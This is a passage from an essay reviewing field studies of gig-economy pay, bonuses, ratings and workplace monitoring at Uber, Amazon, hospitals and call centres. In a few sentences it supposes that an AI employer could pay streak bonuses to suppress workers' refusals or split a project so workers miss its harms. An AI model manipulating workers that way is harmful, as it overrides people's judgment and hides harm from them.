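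An and colleagues explain this by free entry. Anyone can sign up to deliver, so higher pay per task attracts newcomers until the extra waiting between tasks cancels out the gain. Within three months, newcomers were doing most of Seattle's deliveries. Higher pay drew in more labour, as theory predicts, but it came from new couriers rather than more effort by existing ones. Occasional couriers kept about as many tasks as before, but they did only around six a month, so the higher rate made little difference to their income.

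The result depends on how the companies reacted as well as on the law. If they had left the tipping screens unchanged or limited sign-ups, regular couriers might have kept some of the gain. The result is also relevant to Li and colleagues' suggestion that guarantees like Lyft's could replace minimum-pay laws. They followed drivers for only three months, and if better terms keep attracting new drivers, gains in Los Angeles could shrink in the same way. A guaranteed 70% of the fare also doesn't prevent low pay when fares are low.

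### Bonuses, praise and a choice of jobs

The Uber, Lyft and Seattle studies relied on changes made by companies or legislators. Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* describes an experiment in which a Thai food-delivery platform deliberately varied its bonuses. In July and August 2025, 30 regions outside Bangkok rotated through four kinds of weekly bonus and weeks with no bonus. Every courier in a region got the same scheme, because couriers in one town compete for orders and a bonus for some would have affected the rest. Two of the schemes rewarded time online and two rewarded completed deliveries. Some paid out for a single day, and others only for a run of days.

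Sinchaisri (2026), in *Designing & Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, a conference presentation, gives the effects on the share of offers that couriers accepted, compared with no bonus:

| Bonus | What the courier had to do | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily hours | Be online long enough that day | +1.3 |
| Daily orders | Complete enough deliveries that day | +3.2 |
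| Streak hours | Be online long enough on several days | +3.5 |
| Streak orders | Complete enough deliveries on each day of a run | +6.2 |

None of the bonuses changed couriers' hours online much. They mostly made couriers less selective about which jobs they accepted, especially when the money depended on finishing deliveries day after day. A courier who earns a bonus for hours online can still turn down a bad job, but when the bonus depends on completed orders, each refusal also puts it at risk.

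The thresholds also affected when couriers stopped working. Under the daily orders bonus, 58.8% of couriers who reached the target stopped within three more deliveries, and more than one in five stopped exactly on it. Far fewer stopped at the daily target when it was part of a streak, because the next day's work still counted towards the payout.

Sinchaisri's most striking result is that the same bonus can work very differently depending on the previous week's bonus. In the ten regions that the platform classed as "swing" markets, the streak-orders bonus raised acceptance by 22.5 points after a week of the daily-hours bonus, but lowered it by 0.7 points after a week of the daily-orders bonus. The proposed explanation is plausible: the hours bonus gets people into the habit of logging on, and the orders bonus then gives them a reason to accept more. But the assignment schedule has only one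 swing region for each sequence, so the result compares Nakhon Si Thammarat in July with Prachinburi in August, and other differences between them could have contributed to the gap. Across all 30 regions, the order of the bonuses had no clear effect on acceptance.

Platforms offer praise as well as money. Yaraghi, Ramesh and Tayi (2024), in *Pay, Pat, and Clawback*, ran 12 randomised trials with a large on-demand platform. Bonuses and non-monetary rewards, such as digital badges for good work, each increased participation. When the platform offered both together, the bonuses had less effect than alone. Presenting rewards as something workers could lose made the badges more effective but did not significantly change the effect of the bonuses.

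This is motivation crowding out in reverse, with praise weakening the effect of money. In the University at Buffalo's *The surprising way to motivate digital gig economy workers* (2024), Ramesh suggests that low earners feel short-changed by praise, and that people who deal with an app instead of a manager come to see the work as purely transactional. That would fit Frey's view that personal relationships are what make motives fragile. But the trials measured whether people turned up, not how they felt, so the account of their feelings is Ramesh's interpretation.

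Workers on the same platform can also respond to the same change in opposite ways. Sliwka and co-authors reduced commission rates in a field experiment with gig workers. Performance fell among those with less interest in the work for its own sake and rose among those with more, so an average across the two groups would have hidden most of the effect.

The last trial varied how much choice riders had over their orders. In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Chan, Kyung and colleagues worked with one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions and randomly assigned its members to three groups. The first group was given orders by an algorithm with no choice, the second chose from a list that an AI system recommended, and the third worked without AI. According to Kyung's summary of the trial, riders who chose from the list took longer over deliveries than riders who had no choice, but earned more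 profit for the distance they travelled. They also reported a stronger sense of skill and autonomy than the other two groups.

A platform that looked only at delivery time would conclude that letting riders choose was a mistake, but the riders' own profit improved. The riders were union members, who may value autonomy more than most couriers do. The trial also doesn't show whether they would use the same freedom to avoid harming someone else.

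### Refusals without reasons

None of these studies measures whether workers refuse jobs because of harm to others. They don't record why a worker turned a job down, and no researcher varied how harmful the jobs were. The results are therefore not evidence that couriers lack scruples.

A study could hold pay constant and vary the harm. Suppose couriers refuse 10% of ordinary orders and 30% of orders they have reason to think will hurt someone. The extra 20 percentage points would come from conscience, or perhaps from fear of blame. Researchers could then raise the pay for the harmful orders until the gap closed, which would show how much money it takes to overcome the objection.

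Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, ran field experiments on two online labour platforms and found that a message about the employer's gifts to charity made workers more willing to do extra work. The workers most inclined to help others responded most. So at least some gig workers care what an employer does to third parties, even an employer they deal with only online. They might well do less for an employer they knew to be causing harm, but Burbano's result doesn't establish that, and refusing paid work is a bigger sacrifice than volunteering a little extra. The result also suggests that an employer with a harmful aim could win workers over cheaply by publicising its donations.

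The Thai bonuses offer indirect evidence about refusal. They increased the cost of turning down a job for any reason, and couriers turned down fewer. Someone with a firm moral objection might be the last to give way, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whose refusals disappeared. A company or an AI that wanted fewer awkward refusals could pay for streaks without knowing why people refused.

### Judging one's own interest

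A worker has to know what her pay is worth to her before she can weigh it against harm to somebody else, and several of these studies suggest that she often can't tell. Drivers interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) said opaque fares made their earnings hard to predict. To decide whether to keep driving, a driver needs to know her hourly income after costs, with waiting time counted, but the app gives her a price for one trip. When base pay per task more than doubled in Seattle, a courier might reasonably have thought she was getting a large raise, but monthly earnings soon returned to where they started.

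Uber's drivers also can't see the fare, so some used to ask their passengers. "The lady paid £64 but I was getting exactly 50%," one told Binns and colleagues. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. In December 2024 it began to show drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. Even a published rule may leave people unsure about their pay. When Lyft announced its guarantee, the Star Tribune's *Twin Cities Lyft drivers hopeful but wary of company's new pay structure* quoted a Minnesota driver who wondered what "external fees" the company would add to each ride.

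Drivers are equally unsure what penalty they face for declining a job. One in the British workshop described getting no offers after rejecting two in a row, and asking himself, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" Demand may just have been low for a few minutes. He couldn't find out, so the safer choice was to accept the next job whether it suited him or not. A driver with a moral objection to a job faces the same uncertainty, and will probably overestimate the penalty if she can't risk testing it.

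A driver can see without any data that a passenger is frightened, or that a delivery deadline would mean running red lights. Opaque pay matters more for harms that appear only across many jobs. Binns and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan which found that ride-hailing prices had unequal effects on different neighbourhoods. A driver who sees one trip at a time, without the fare, could work for years without noticing this. People working for an AI that gave them small pieces of its project could likewise fail to notice harm done by the project as a whole.

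Workers can get around this by pooling what they know, and some drivers log off together to push up prices. But pooling takes organisation. The British audit needed a legal right to the data, a campaign group willing to make 258 requests, and researchers who could match payments to trips by timestamp, because Uber's files had no trip number linking the two.

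## Field studies of ratings, targets and electronic monitoring

Apps log which jobs a worker takes but not how carefully she does them, so the pay experiments could not test the prediction that workers take less care when care is unmeasured and competes with measured work. Other records sometimes capture care. Inspectors record speeding and crashes, employers must report injuries, and a soap dispenser can count how often people use it. With such records, researchers can see what happens to the rest of a job when software starts to monitor one part of it.

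### Truckers' electronic logs

US law limits how long truck drivers may work, to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the government began requiring an electronic logging device in nearly every semi-truck. It had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, checked this against roadside inspections and crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a comparison group to measure how much more the smaller firms changed.

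Drivers did start to obey the limits on hours. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive reported that the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the rule to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. According to a summary from the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen.

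The likely reason is that these drivers still earned more by covering more miles. Suppose a driver has 600 miles to cover and the law allows her 10 hours at the wheel. With a paper log, she could drive for 12 hours at 50 miles an hour and write down 10. With an electronic log, she has to average 60 to finish in 10 hours. The electronic log changes her chance of getting caught working too long, but not her pay or the distance. The study therefore comes close to varying the monitoring while holding the incentive fixed, which few field studies do.

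The evidence is stronger on violations than on crashes. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported early results in which accidents rose by 9% at carriers with two to twenty trucks, but the published paper says only that crashes may have increased. The records also end less than nine months after the rule took effect, and drivers may have adapted better since then.

If drivers neglect what nobody measures, a carrier could start measuring it. CCJ, another trade magazine, quoted a critic of the study who had seen speeding violations fall and credited tracking systems that report a truck's speed to the office. The multitasking model would predict this drop. Tracking may also explain why the small firms did worst, since a driver who owns her only truck has nobody in an office monitoring her speed.

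*Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, records that the regulator has since withdrawn a proposal for speed limiters on heavy vehicles because trucks moving slower than the traffic around them were a hazard. The regulator has also introduced two pilot programmes to study whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. These could test the explanation above, because if a strict clock makes drivers hurry, a looser one should make them hurry less.

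### Delivery deadlines in China

The truckers' time limit came from a law meant to protect them, but for food couriers in China, the delivery platforms' own software set the limits. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation in which riders for Meituan and Ele.me, the two largest delivery apps, described running red lights and riding against traffic to meet deadlines that kept getting shorter. Riders who saved time by breaking traffic rules could make the next deadline shorter, an effect similar to the warehouse pickers' rising target.

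The article caused an outcry, and both companies responded within days. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. In July 2021 Chinese regulators told platforms to relax deadlines and not to set riders' targets by the "strictest algorithm".

Riders' accounts are good evidence that riders knew the deadlines were dangerous and rode dangerously anyway. They are weaker evidence of how many traffic violations the deadlines caused, because riders paid by the order have a reason to jump red lights even without a deadline. The companies' quick response shows that reporting can work when it reaches the public, although Ele.me's first response left the decision about a rider's safety to the customer.

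### Speed and injuries at Amazon

Amazon collected evidence on its own warehouses, and its teams disagreed about how to interpret it. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which covers labour, describes an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria. The study began after the company's injury rates fell 40% below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic, when Amazon had stopped monitoring how fast people worked, paused automatic warnings to the slowest workers and allowed unlimited unpaid time off.

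The Soteria team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and looked at 42 factors that might explain the fall in injuries. It concluded that the pause in warnings and the extra time off had both reduced injuries. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for speed. The team asked to keep the pause while it did further research, and seems to have proposed a trial of more generous time off. Amazon's leaders rejected both and asked for proposals that would not harm productivity or on-time delivery.

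The team then worked out how fast people could go without more injuries. By one calculation, pickers in robotic warehouses could go from 282 items an hour to 341, but only if Amazon also made several other changes, including full staffing and an increase of more than 600% in unpaid time off. In a 2021 trial of job rotation, injuries to muscles and joints fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on other work. The average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, although the company has said publicly that it uses some job rotation.

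Soteria's findings are suggestive, but they come from an unusual few months when staffing and orders were changing and people may have become more or less willing to report an injury. Amazon stopped monitoring speed about two weeks before it paused the warnings, and the unlimited time off began at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of being watched, being punished and being able to rest. The doubling of risk after a warning is also ambiguous, since a worker who is already in pain is likely to slow down, get a warning and then report an injury. A cleaner test would keep the scanners running everywhere but suspend the warnings in half the warehouses, chosen at random.

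In 2022 a second Amazon team, Core AI, reviewed the data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that people who worked faster had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, a quality it called "frailty".

That comparison has a serious weakness, which Core AI acknowledged. The team could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether people got hurt because they were slow or slowed down because they were hurt. One worker told the committee that he used to manage 212 picks an hour but could do only 55 after injuring his shoulder. In Core AI's data he might look like a slow worker with a high risk of injury. The team also did not know how fast Amazon expected people to work, only how fast they worked. This matters because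 a picker may hurt her back trying to get from 150 items to 200, even if a fitter colleague can manage 250 comfortably.

Amazon rejected the committee's report. It says that between 2019 and 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that caused at least a day off work fell by 75%, while deliveries got faster. But Amazon also says it sped up deliveries by moving stock closer to customers, not by pushing people harder. If so, the trend is weak evidence of what happens to a picker when her target goes up.

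A court case in Washington State supports Amazon more strongly. After six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, a judge threw out the state's citations against the company and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The decision survived an appeal. Amazon also points out that the committee interviewed 135 people out of a US workforce of more than 800,000. These people had come forward with their stories, so the interviews cannot show how common their experiences are.

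Even the comparison of injury rates is disputed. The committee calculates that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. Amazon compares its large warehouses only with employers of more than 1,000 people, arguing that these warehouses average 1,400. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of targets, because warehouses also differ in what people lift and how much of the work robots do.

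Heavy lifting is the report's clearest example of care that goes unmeasured. Amazon's rules call for two people to lift anything between 50 and 100 pounds, but workers say that leaving their station to help a colleague can add idle time to their own record. They may therefore know the safe way to lift and still have a reason not to help each other.

Whichever team was right about the statistics, somebody at Amazon noticed a possible harm and reported it, with data, to people who could act. The company made one change that Soteria had asked for, sending automatic warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but later reversed it. It also approved a trial of more frequent safety meetings for new staff, and concluded that these reduced muscle and joint injuries. It did not slow the robots, although Soteria had wanted to add 10 to 15 seconds between deliveries of shelves.

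### Hand washing with and without a badge

Hospitals are a good place to test the prediction that monitoring weakens people's own reasons for acting well, because nurses already know why clean hands matter. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units that gave staff radio badges. The system logged when someone entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser. Managers could see each person's record.

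The units switched the system on at different times over three years. If hand washing had improved because of, say, a national campaign, it should also have improved in the units that did not yet have the system. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the badges from general trends. Their data covered more than 20 million occasions when someone should have washed their hands.

Electronic badges increased hand washing among hospital staff, at least for a while. Before the badges, staff typically washed their hands on fewer than half the occasions when they should have. With badges, the average was about 55%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). Hand washing improved in 55 of the 71 units. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use peaked in the twentieth month and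 was back to its first-month level by the end of the third year.

Twelve of the units stopped using the badges, typically after a year, when the budget ran out. Some of these units kept counting how often people used the dispensers, and use fell below its level before the badges. RFID Journal gives a compliance rate of about 46% before the badges and 44% after them, while UCLA Anderson Review reports that use per bed fell from 35 times a day to 28.4, a drop of nearly a fifth.

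Under a simple model of effort, hand washing would have returned to its old level when monitoring ended, so its failure to do so is the best field evidence of motivation crowding out in these studies. Staats and his co-authors suggest that people who used to wash their hands for their patients' sake began doing it for the record, and did not return to their old reason once the record stopped. But staff may instead have taken the end of the programme as a sign that management no longer cared about hygiene. A hospital that can't afford badges may also be cutting staff, and rushed nurses skip hand washing whatever their motives. The researchers used the manufacturer's data and did not visit the hospitals, so they could not check these explanations.

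Staats and colleagues also found that monitoring helped more in units where compliance was already high. This fits poorly with crowding out, since if being watched replaced conscience, we would expect the most conscientious units to gain least. Perhaps monitoring supports a shared norm while it lasts, by showing people who care that their colleagues will have to care too, and does damage only when it ends. A sharper test would be whether compliance also fell furthest after monitoring ended in the units with the strongest norms, but a dozen units are too few to tell.

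Dispenser use is itself a proxy. Staff could press the lever without cleaning their hands, and the goal is fewer infections. Genovesi, in *Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients*, reports that infections at 25 hospitals were on average 47% lower in 2024 than before monitoring. However, Genovesi works for the company that sells the system and compared the hospitals only with their own earlier rates. Hospitals where monitoring fails are also likely to drop out of a sample of clients. Levin, Razon and colleagues, in *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, describe an intensive-care unit that tried individual bracelets and eventually removed the whole system as a failure.

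### Theft in restaurants

Monitoring one kind of behaviour can also improve another. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that installed software to look for signs of theft in the sales records. A waiter might take cash for a meal and then cancel the bill. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest staff left.

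The truckers drove less safely when software monitored their hours, while the waiters sold more when software monitored them for theft. A plausible reason is that the two groups had different ways to replace lost income. Truckers who could no longer drive extra hours could still drive faster, while waiters who could no longer pocket the price of a meal could earn more in tips by serving more food and drink. If that is right, an employer trying to predict the effect of monitoring should ask how workers will try to replace the income they lose.

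Sales are an imperfect measure of care, though, because a waiter who works harder for tips may sell more by looking after her customers better or by persuading them to order another bottle of wine.

### Why almost everyone gets five stars

Restaurants and hospitals monitor their staff with software, but platforms leave much of the monitoring to customers, whose ratings are useful only if they are honest. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain part of the rise. In an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they estimated that at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace came from customers applying lower standards.

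They explain this as a self-reinforcing process. Suppose a passenger thinks a ride was good but not outstanding, which she would call four stars. She knows four stars would lower the driver's average, and she doesn't want to hurt him over an ordinary ride, so she gives him five. Other passengers do the same, and the average rises. A four is now further below the average and does the driver more harm, so the next passenger has even more reason not to give one. Eventually, anything less than the top score works as a penalty, whatever the customer meant by it.

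A change at the marketplace supports this account. It first introduced a new kind of private feedback, and customers were candid. Scores started to inflate after the marketplace began making that feedback public. Customers could evidently tell good work from bad all along, but they stopped reporting the difference once doing so could make someone lose work.

Ride-hailing platforms ask customers to act as unpaid supervisors by rating drivers. Many customers quietly refuse to punish drivers with low ratings, which is a small way of refusing to serve the incentive system. Their leniency protects drivers from losing income over minor faults. It can also hide a driver who frightens people, because customers who won't rate an ordinary ride honestly may hesitate to report a bad one. The same reluctance could appear if an AI relied on human ratings to manage its workers.

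Inflated ratings can still carry information, because when nearly everyone gets top marks, the few low ratings are very informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings could identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy.

### From five stars to two thumbs

Customers can harm workers without meaning to, because a four-star rating seems like a compliment but works as a penalty. In 2025 Tristan Botelho and co-authors published a study in *Nature* of a home-services platform that used customers' ratings to calculate workers' pay. Their account of the study, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, reports that customers were less likely to give five stars to non-White workers than to White ones. As a result, non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that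 White workers earned.

The platform then replaced the five stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without warning. After the switch, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, notes that 85% of customers already gave five stars. Suppose one worker gets 85 fives and 15 fours from 100 customers, and another, whose work is just as good, gets 80 fives and 20 fours. Their averages are 4.85 and 4.80, so a pay formula with a cutoff at 4.83 would pay them differently. If customers choose between thumbs up and thumbs down instead, and everyone who gave a four was satisfied, both workers get 100 thumbs up. The customers may be as biased as before, but they can no longer express a slight bias by giving a four instead of a five.

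The researchers supplemented nearly 70,000 observations from the platform's records with online experiments. In the experiments, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-White workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, but the gap was smaller when they chose between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Telling people to consider only whether the work was good or bad also reduced the gap, even with five stars. However, the field study covered only men on a single platform. Thumbs ratings also discard real differences in quality along with imagined ones, and a customer who is prejudiced enough can still give a thumbs-down.

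Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence that customers at a US restaurant chain discriminated by race and gender, so the problem is not limited to apps. Like the unequal ride prices between neighbourhoods, the gap shows up only across many jobs, and a worker sees only his own ratings.

### A score for every call

In call centres, software has started to do the rating as well. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight UK call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that judges the mood of a conversation (sentiment analysis). Union representatives said that scores based on this analysis could change the variable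 part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. At that rate, a worker who normally gets £300 a month in variable pay could lose £120 for a bad score.

Supervisors used to judge call-center agents by listening to a sample of their calls. The argument for software is that it scores every call, so an agent's score no longer depends on whether the supervisor happened to pick a bad one. But scoring every call also leaves agents less room for small acts of kindness that break the rules, whether the employer is a human or an AI. Suppose a supervisor used to listen to 5 of an agent's 500 calls each month. If the agent broke the script once to help a confused customer, there was a 99% chance that the supervisor wouldn't hear that call. Software that scores every call will record the lapse, and it may count against her.

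The agents are unsure what the software rewards. Managers and its suppliers say it analyses only the technical content of a call, but many of the union representatives suspected that it also picks up tone, and perhaps accent. Many managers did not understand the system well either. Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation, so they could not tell what to fix.

Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Call centres that allow challenges may also treat workers better in other ways, which could explain the difference, and the interviews were with union representatives, who hear more from people with complaints. Being able to challenge a score also doesn't necessarily give workers influence over the goal. A manager may correct a score because the software transcribed a call wrongly, without questioning whether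 agents should get points for talking customers out of cancelling. Pannini and Benassi found that in many cases employers consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the system.

The survey doesn't measure how customers fared, so it can't show whether care rose or fell. Researchers could find out by comparing complaints or repeat calls before and after the scoring began, separately for call centres that tie the scores to pay and those that use them only for training. This would also distinguish the effect of the incentive from that of being recorded.

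### Volunteers who argued with a bot

People had much more influence over a bot on Wikipedia. *When Bots Evaluate Humans*, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026 by Jason Thatcher and four co-authors, examines the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that removed edits it classified as vandalism. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process, according to Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026). ClueBot caught about 70% of the problem edits at the time, but it could also remove edits by people who had done nothing wrong.

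Editors who objected could not change the bot themselves, but they could appeal to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do and could require the developers to do more work on it. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell.

The business school presents this as evidence that workers push back when bots gain authority over them. It shows that people can succeed in doing so, but under conditions that few employees have. The editors were volunteers, so they could not lose pay by objecting. They argued in public, before the bot had final approval, and the committee had no profits to protect. The editors and the bot's developers also all wanted an encyclopedia without vandalism, and disagreed only about how to get it. None of these advantages was certain for the call-centre agents, most of whom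 had less say over when the software arrived. A study of public debates also leaves out editors who saw a bot delete their work and never came back.

Wikipedia still needed such bots despite the pushback. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied four periods in early 2011 when a successor, ClueBot NG, stopped working for days or weeks. Bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, but most were eventually removed, so the rest of Wikipedia's quality control had not deteriorated while the bot was running. This result is more encouraging than the one from the hospitals, though the outages were short and the editors had never worn monitoring badges.

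## Interviews, workplace observation and surveys

Unlike the Wikipedia editors who argued about ClueBot, couriers and pickers rarely leave a public record of their reasons, so researchers who want to know why they go along with software have to ask them or work alongside them. Researchers usually find that people comply partly because the work leaves them small choices, and making those choices well is absorbing.

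### Making out

The idea comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a factory and published a book about it in 1979. The factory paid a bonus for output above a quota. Operators called easy jobs "gravy" and hard ones "stinkers". They settled for basic pay on stinkers and either sped up or took more frequent breaks on gravy jobs. They called beating the quota "making out", and it was the main topic of conversation on the shop floor.

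Burawoy noticed that he cared about making out (beating the quota) more than the money could explain. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, quote his admission that he was "spontaneously cooperating with management". He argued that anyone who plays a game accepts its rules. An operator working out how to beat the quota isn't asking why there is a quota or who keeps the profit, and nobody has to threaten him to make him work hard.

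Burawoy's factory gave workers reasons to cooperate besides games. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), which applies his theory to algorithmic management, points out that his account also included career paths and prospects inside the firm. Most apps offer couriers no such prospects. If couriers consent in Burawoy's sense, games must explain more of their consent than they did in his factory.

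### Two games for drivers

In *"Making Out" While Driving*, Cameron (2022) looked for such games in ride-hailing. Over four years she conducted 136 interviews with 63 drivers in 23 North American cities. She also took notes on 112 rides as a passenger, and her research included 160 hours of observation as a driver.

She found that drivers play two games. In what she calls the relational game, they try to give passengers a good ride and use their ratings to keep score. One driver carried chargers, blankets and an umbrella for passengers. In the efficiency game, drivers try to make the most money in the least time driving. They avoid conversation and refuse to stop for fast food, and some keep their own accounts in spreadsheets because they don't trust the app's figures.

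Drivers in both games make choices all day. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is algorithmic management too controlling*, an interview about a later paper, Cameron estimates that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. She regards each interaction as consent, because the driver makes a small but real choice. She also counts attempts to game the system, since a driver who declines several trips in a row, hoping to push up the fare, is still online, as the company wants.

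That makes the theory hard to refute. If following the app and gaming it both count as consent, almost the only thing left to count as refusal is quitting for good, and people who had quit were unlikely to be in the sample. Cameron met about half of her drivers by hailing rides. When she first interviewed them, they had been driving for an average of fourteen months and had an average rating of 4.87, so people who quit in the first week or lost their accounts had little chance of being included.

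Cameron's best evidence that something besides money motivates drivers is their interest in their ratings. Every driver could recite their rating to two decimal places, and one spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9 for fun. Cameron argues that the higher rating brought no concrete benefit, since the platform required only something in the mid-4s. But a higher rating does give a driver some protection against losing access. Under the invented rule used earlier, in which a driver loses access when the average of her last hundred ratings falls below 4.60, a driver at 4.80 would lose access after six one-star ratings in place of fives, and a driver at 4.90 after eight. A nervous driver could find that difference worth two months of effort, though the driver who reported doing it for fun was presumably telling the truth.

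To notice that the software's objective was harming passengers, a driver would need to pay attention to passengers and be suspicious of the software. Drivers playing either game tend to do only one of these. Those playing the relational game pay close attention to passengers, but Cameron found that they tended to trust the app's suggestions about where and when to drive. One credited his earnings to "God and the algorithm". Those playing the efficiency game distrust the software and check its arithmetic, but pay as little attention to passengers as they can.

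Perhaps many drivers have both. Cameron quotes several of the same people under both headings, including one who treasured her reviews and also wanted passengers out of her car quickly. The games look more like moods, or ways of getting through a shift, than types of driver, and someone who switches between them might well combine the two halves.

Complaints can also discourage drivers from helping passengers. One man told Cameron that five or six women had cried in his car, and that a driver who tries to help may get an email from the company accusing him of harassment. He had stopped offering comfort, and he wouldn't touch luggage in case a strap broke. This is reasonable from his point of view, and the company does need to investigate harassment. But if its complaints procedure can't distinguish kindness from harassment, it will discourage both.

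Male drivers in India describe the job much more bleakly. In *From Autonomy to Alienation* (2026), a study with 31 interviews, they portray ride-hailing as work that strips them of dignity. The two studies needn't conflict, because pay, law and the alternatives to driving differ between the settings. But it would be unwise to assume that most people under algorithmic management experience their work as an enjoyable game.

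### Tricks in the warehouse

Cheon and Erickson themselves studied Amazon, where the games are closer to those Burawoy described. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers for two years and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. According to the forums, a newly hired picker must handle over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season.

The workers called their methods "tricks". Here are four of them:

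- A picker whose route is too spread out logs out of her scanner for five minutes. The system gives the route to somebody else, and she logs back in and probably gets a better one.
- A picker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes for items and shelves and scans them where she stands, without walking to each location.
- A man shelving ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten on the shelf together.
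- Someone who needs the toilet asks a friend at the next station to scan an item for her, so that the software doesn't record her as idle.

Only the favour between friends is clearly harmless. The picker who logs out leaves a colleague with the long route. If the man with the books miscounts, the inventory will be wrong and someone else will have to correct it. And if the company calculates targets from recorded rates, as in the earlier example of five pickers, every trick that inflates a rate makes the target harder to meet for people who don't use it.

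Cheon and Erickson class most of these tricks as both resistance and consent, because workers deceive the tracking system to reach the rate that management wants. The researchers thought Amazon was unlikely to act on the tricks they published, since most serve its interest in high rates. Their category for people who refuse to play at all is less convincing. It includes workers who faked their location to clock in from elsewhere, and these workers may object only to having to turn up.

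The interviews also count against the strong version of Burawoy's claim, that nobody can play a game and question its rules at the same time. These workers kept chasing the rate while complaining that the same measure applied to heavy and light items, and that they had to make up for their breaks by working faster afterwards. The interviews are consistent with a weaker version, that chasing the rate takes up attention. One worker described a number in the corner of her screen that moved up and down all day and that she couldn't stop looking at.

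The workers depended on managers as well as on software. When the system recorded a gap in someone's scanning, a manager decided whether to accept the worker's explanation. Two workers said that staying on good terms with managers helped keep their records accurate. A picker who may later need her manager to clear a false record has good reason not to annoy him by criticising the target.

The accounts of workers who helped to run the system are more worrying. One interviewee, who sometimes helped assign other pickers, had resolved to vary their work so that nobody had to pick all day. On busy days, she said, she forgot, and sent someone to pick for ten hours without even saying hello. Another told Cheon that after enough time with the data he stopped caring who the slow person in an aisle was. Both knew from experience what the work was like, but spending the day looking at other people as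 rates was enough to make them overlook it, without any order or bribe. These are two people's recollections, not a measured effect, but if the experience is common, giving human supervisors a dashboard may make them worse at noticing harm to the people on it.

Cheon had difficulty finding workers who would talk, even though she offered payment. Many of those she approached suspected her of working for Amazon, cited a non-disclosure agreement or said they had no energy left. Thirteen of the 16 who agreed were in their twenties. The most frightened and the most exhausted workers are probably missing from the sample, and it is hard to guess whether they would have reported more tricks or fewer.

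### Hidden rating criteria

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied what happens when a labour platform hides its rules from freelancers. He spent more than three years interviewing freelancers, collecting the platform's documents and observing it as a registered user.

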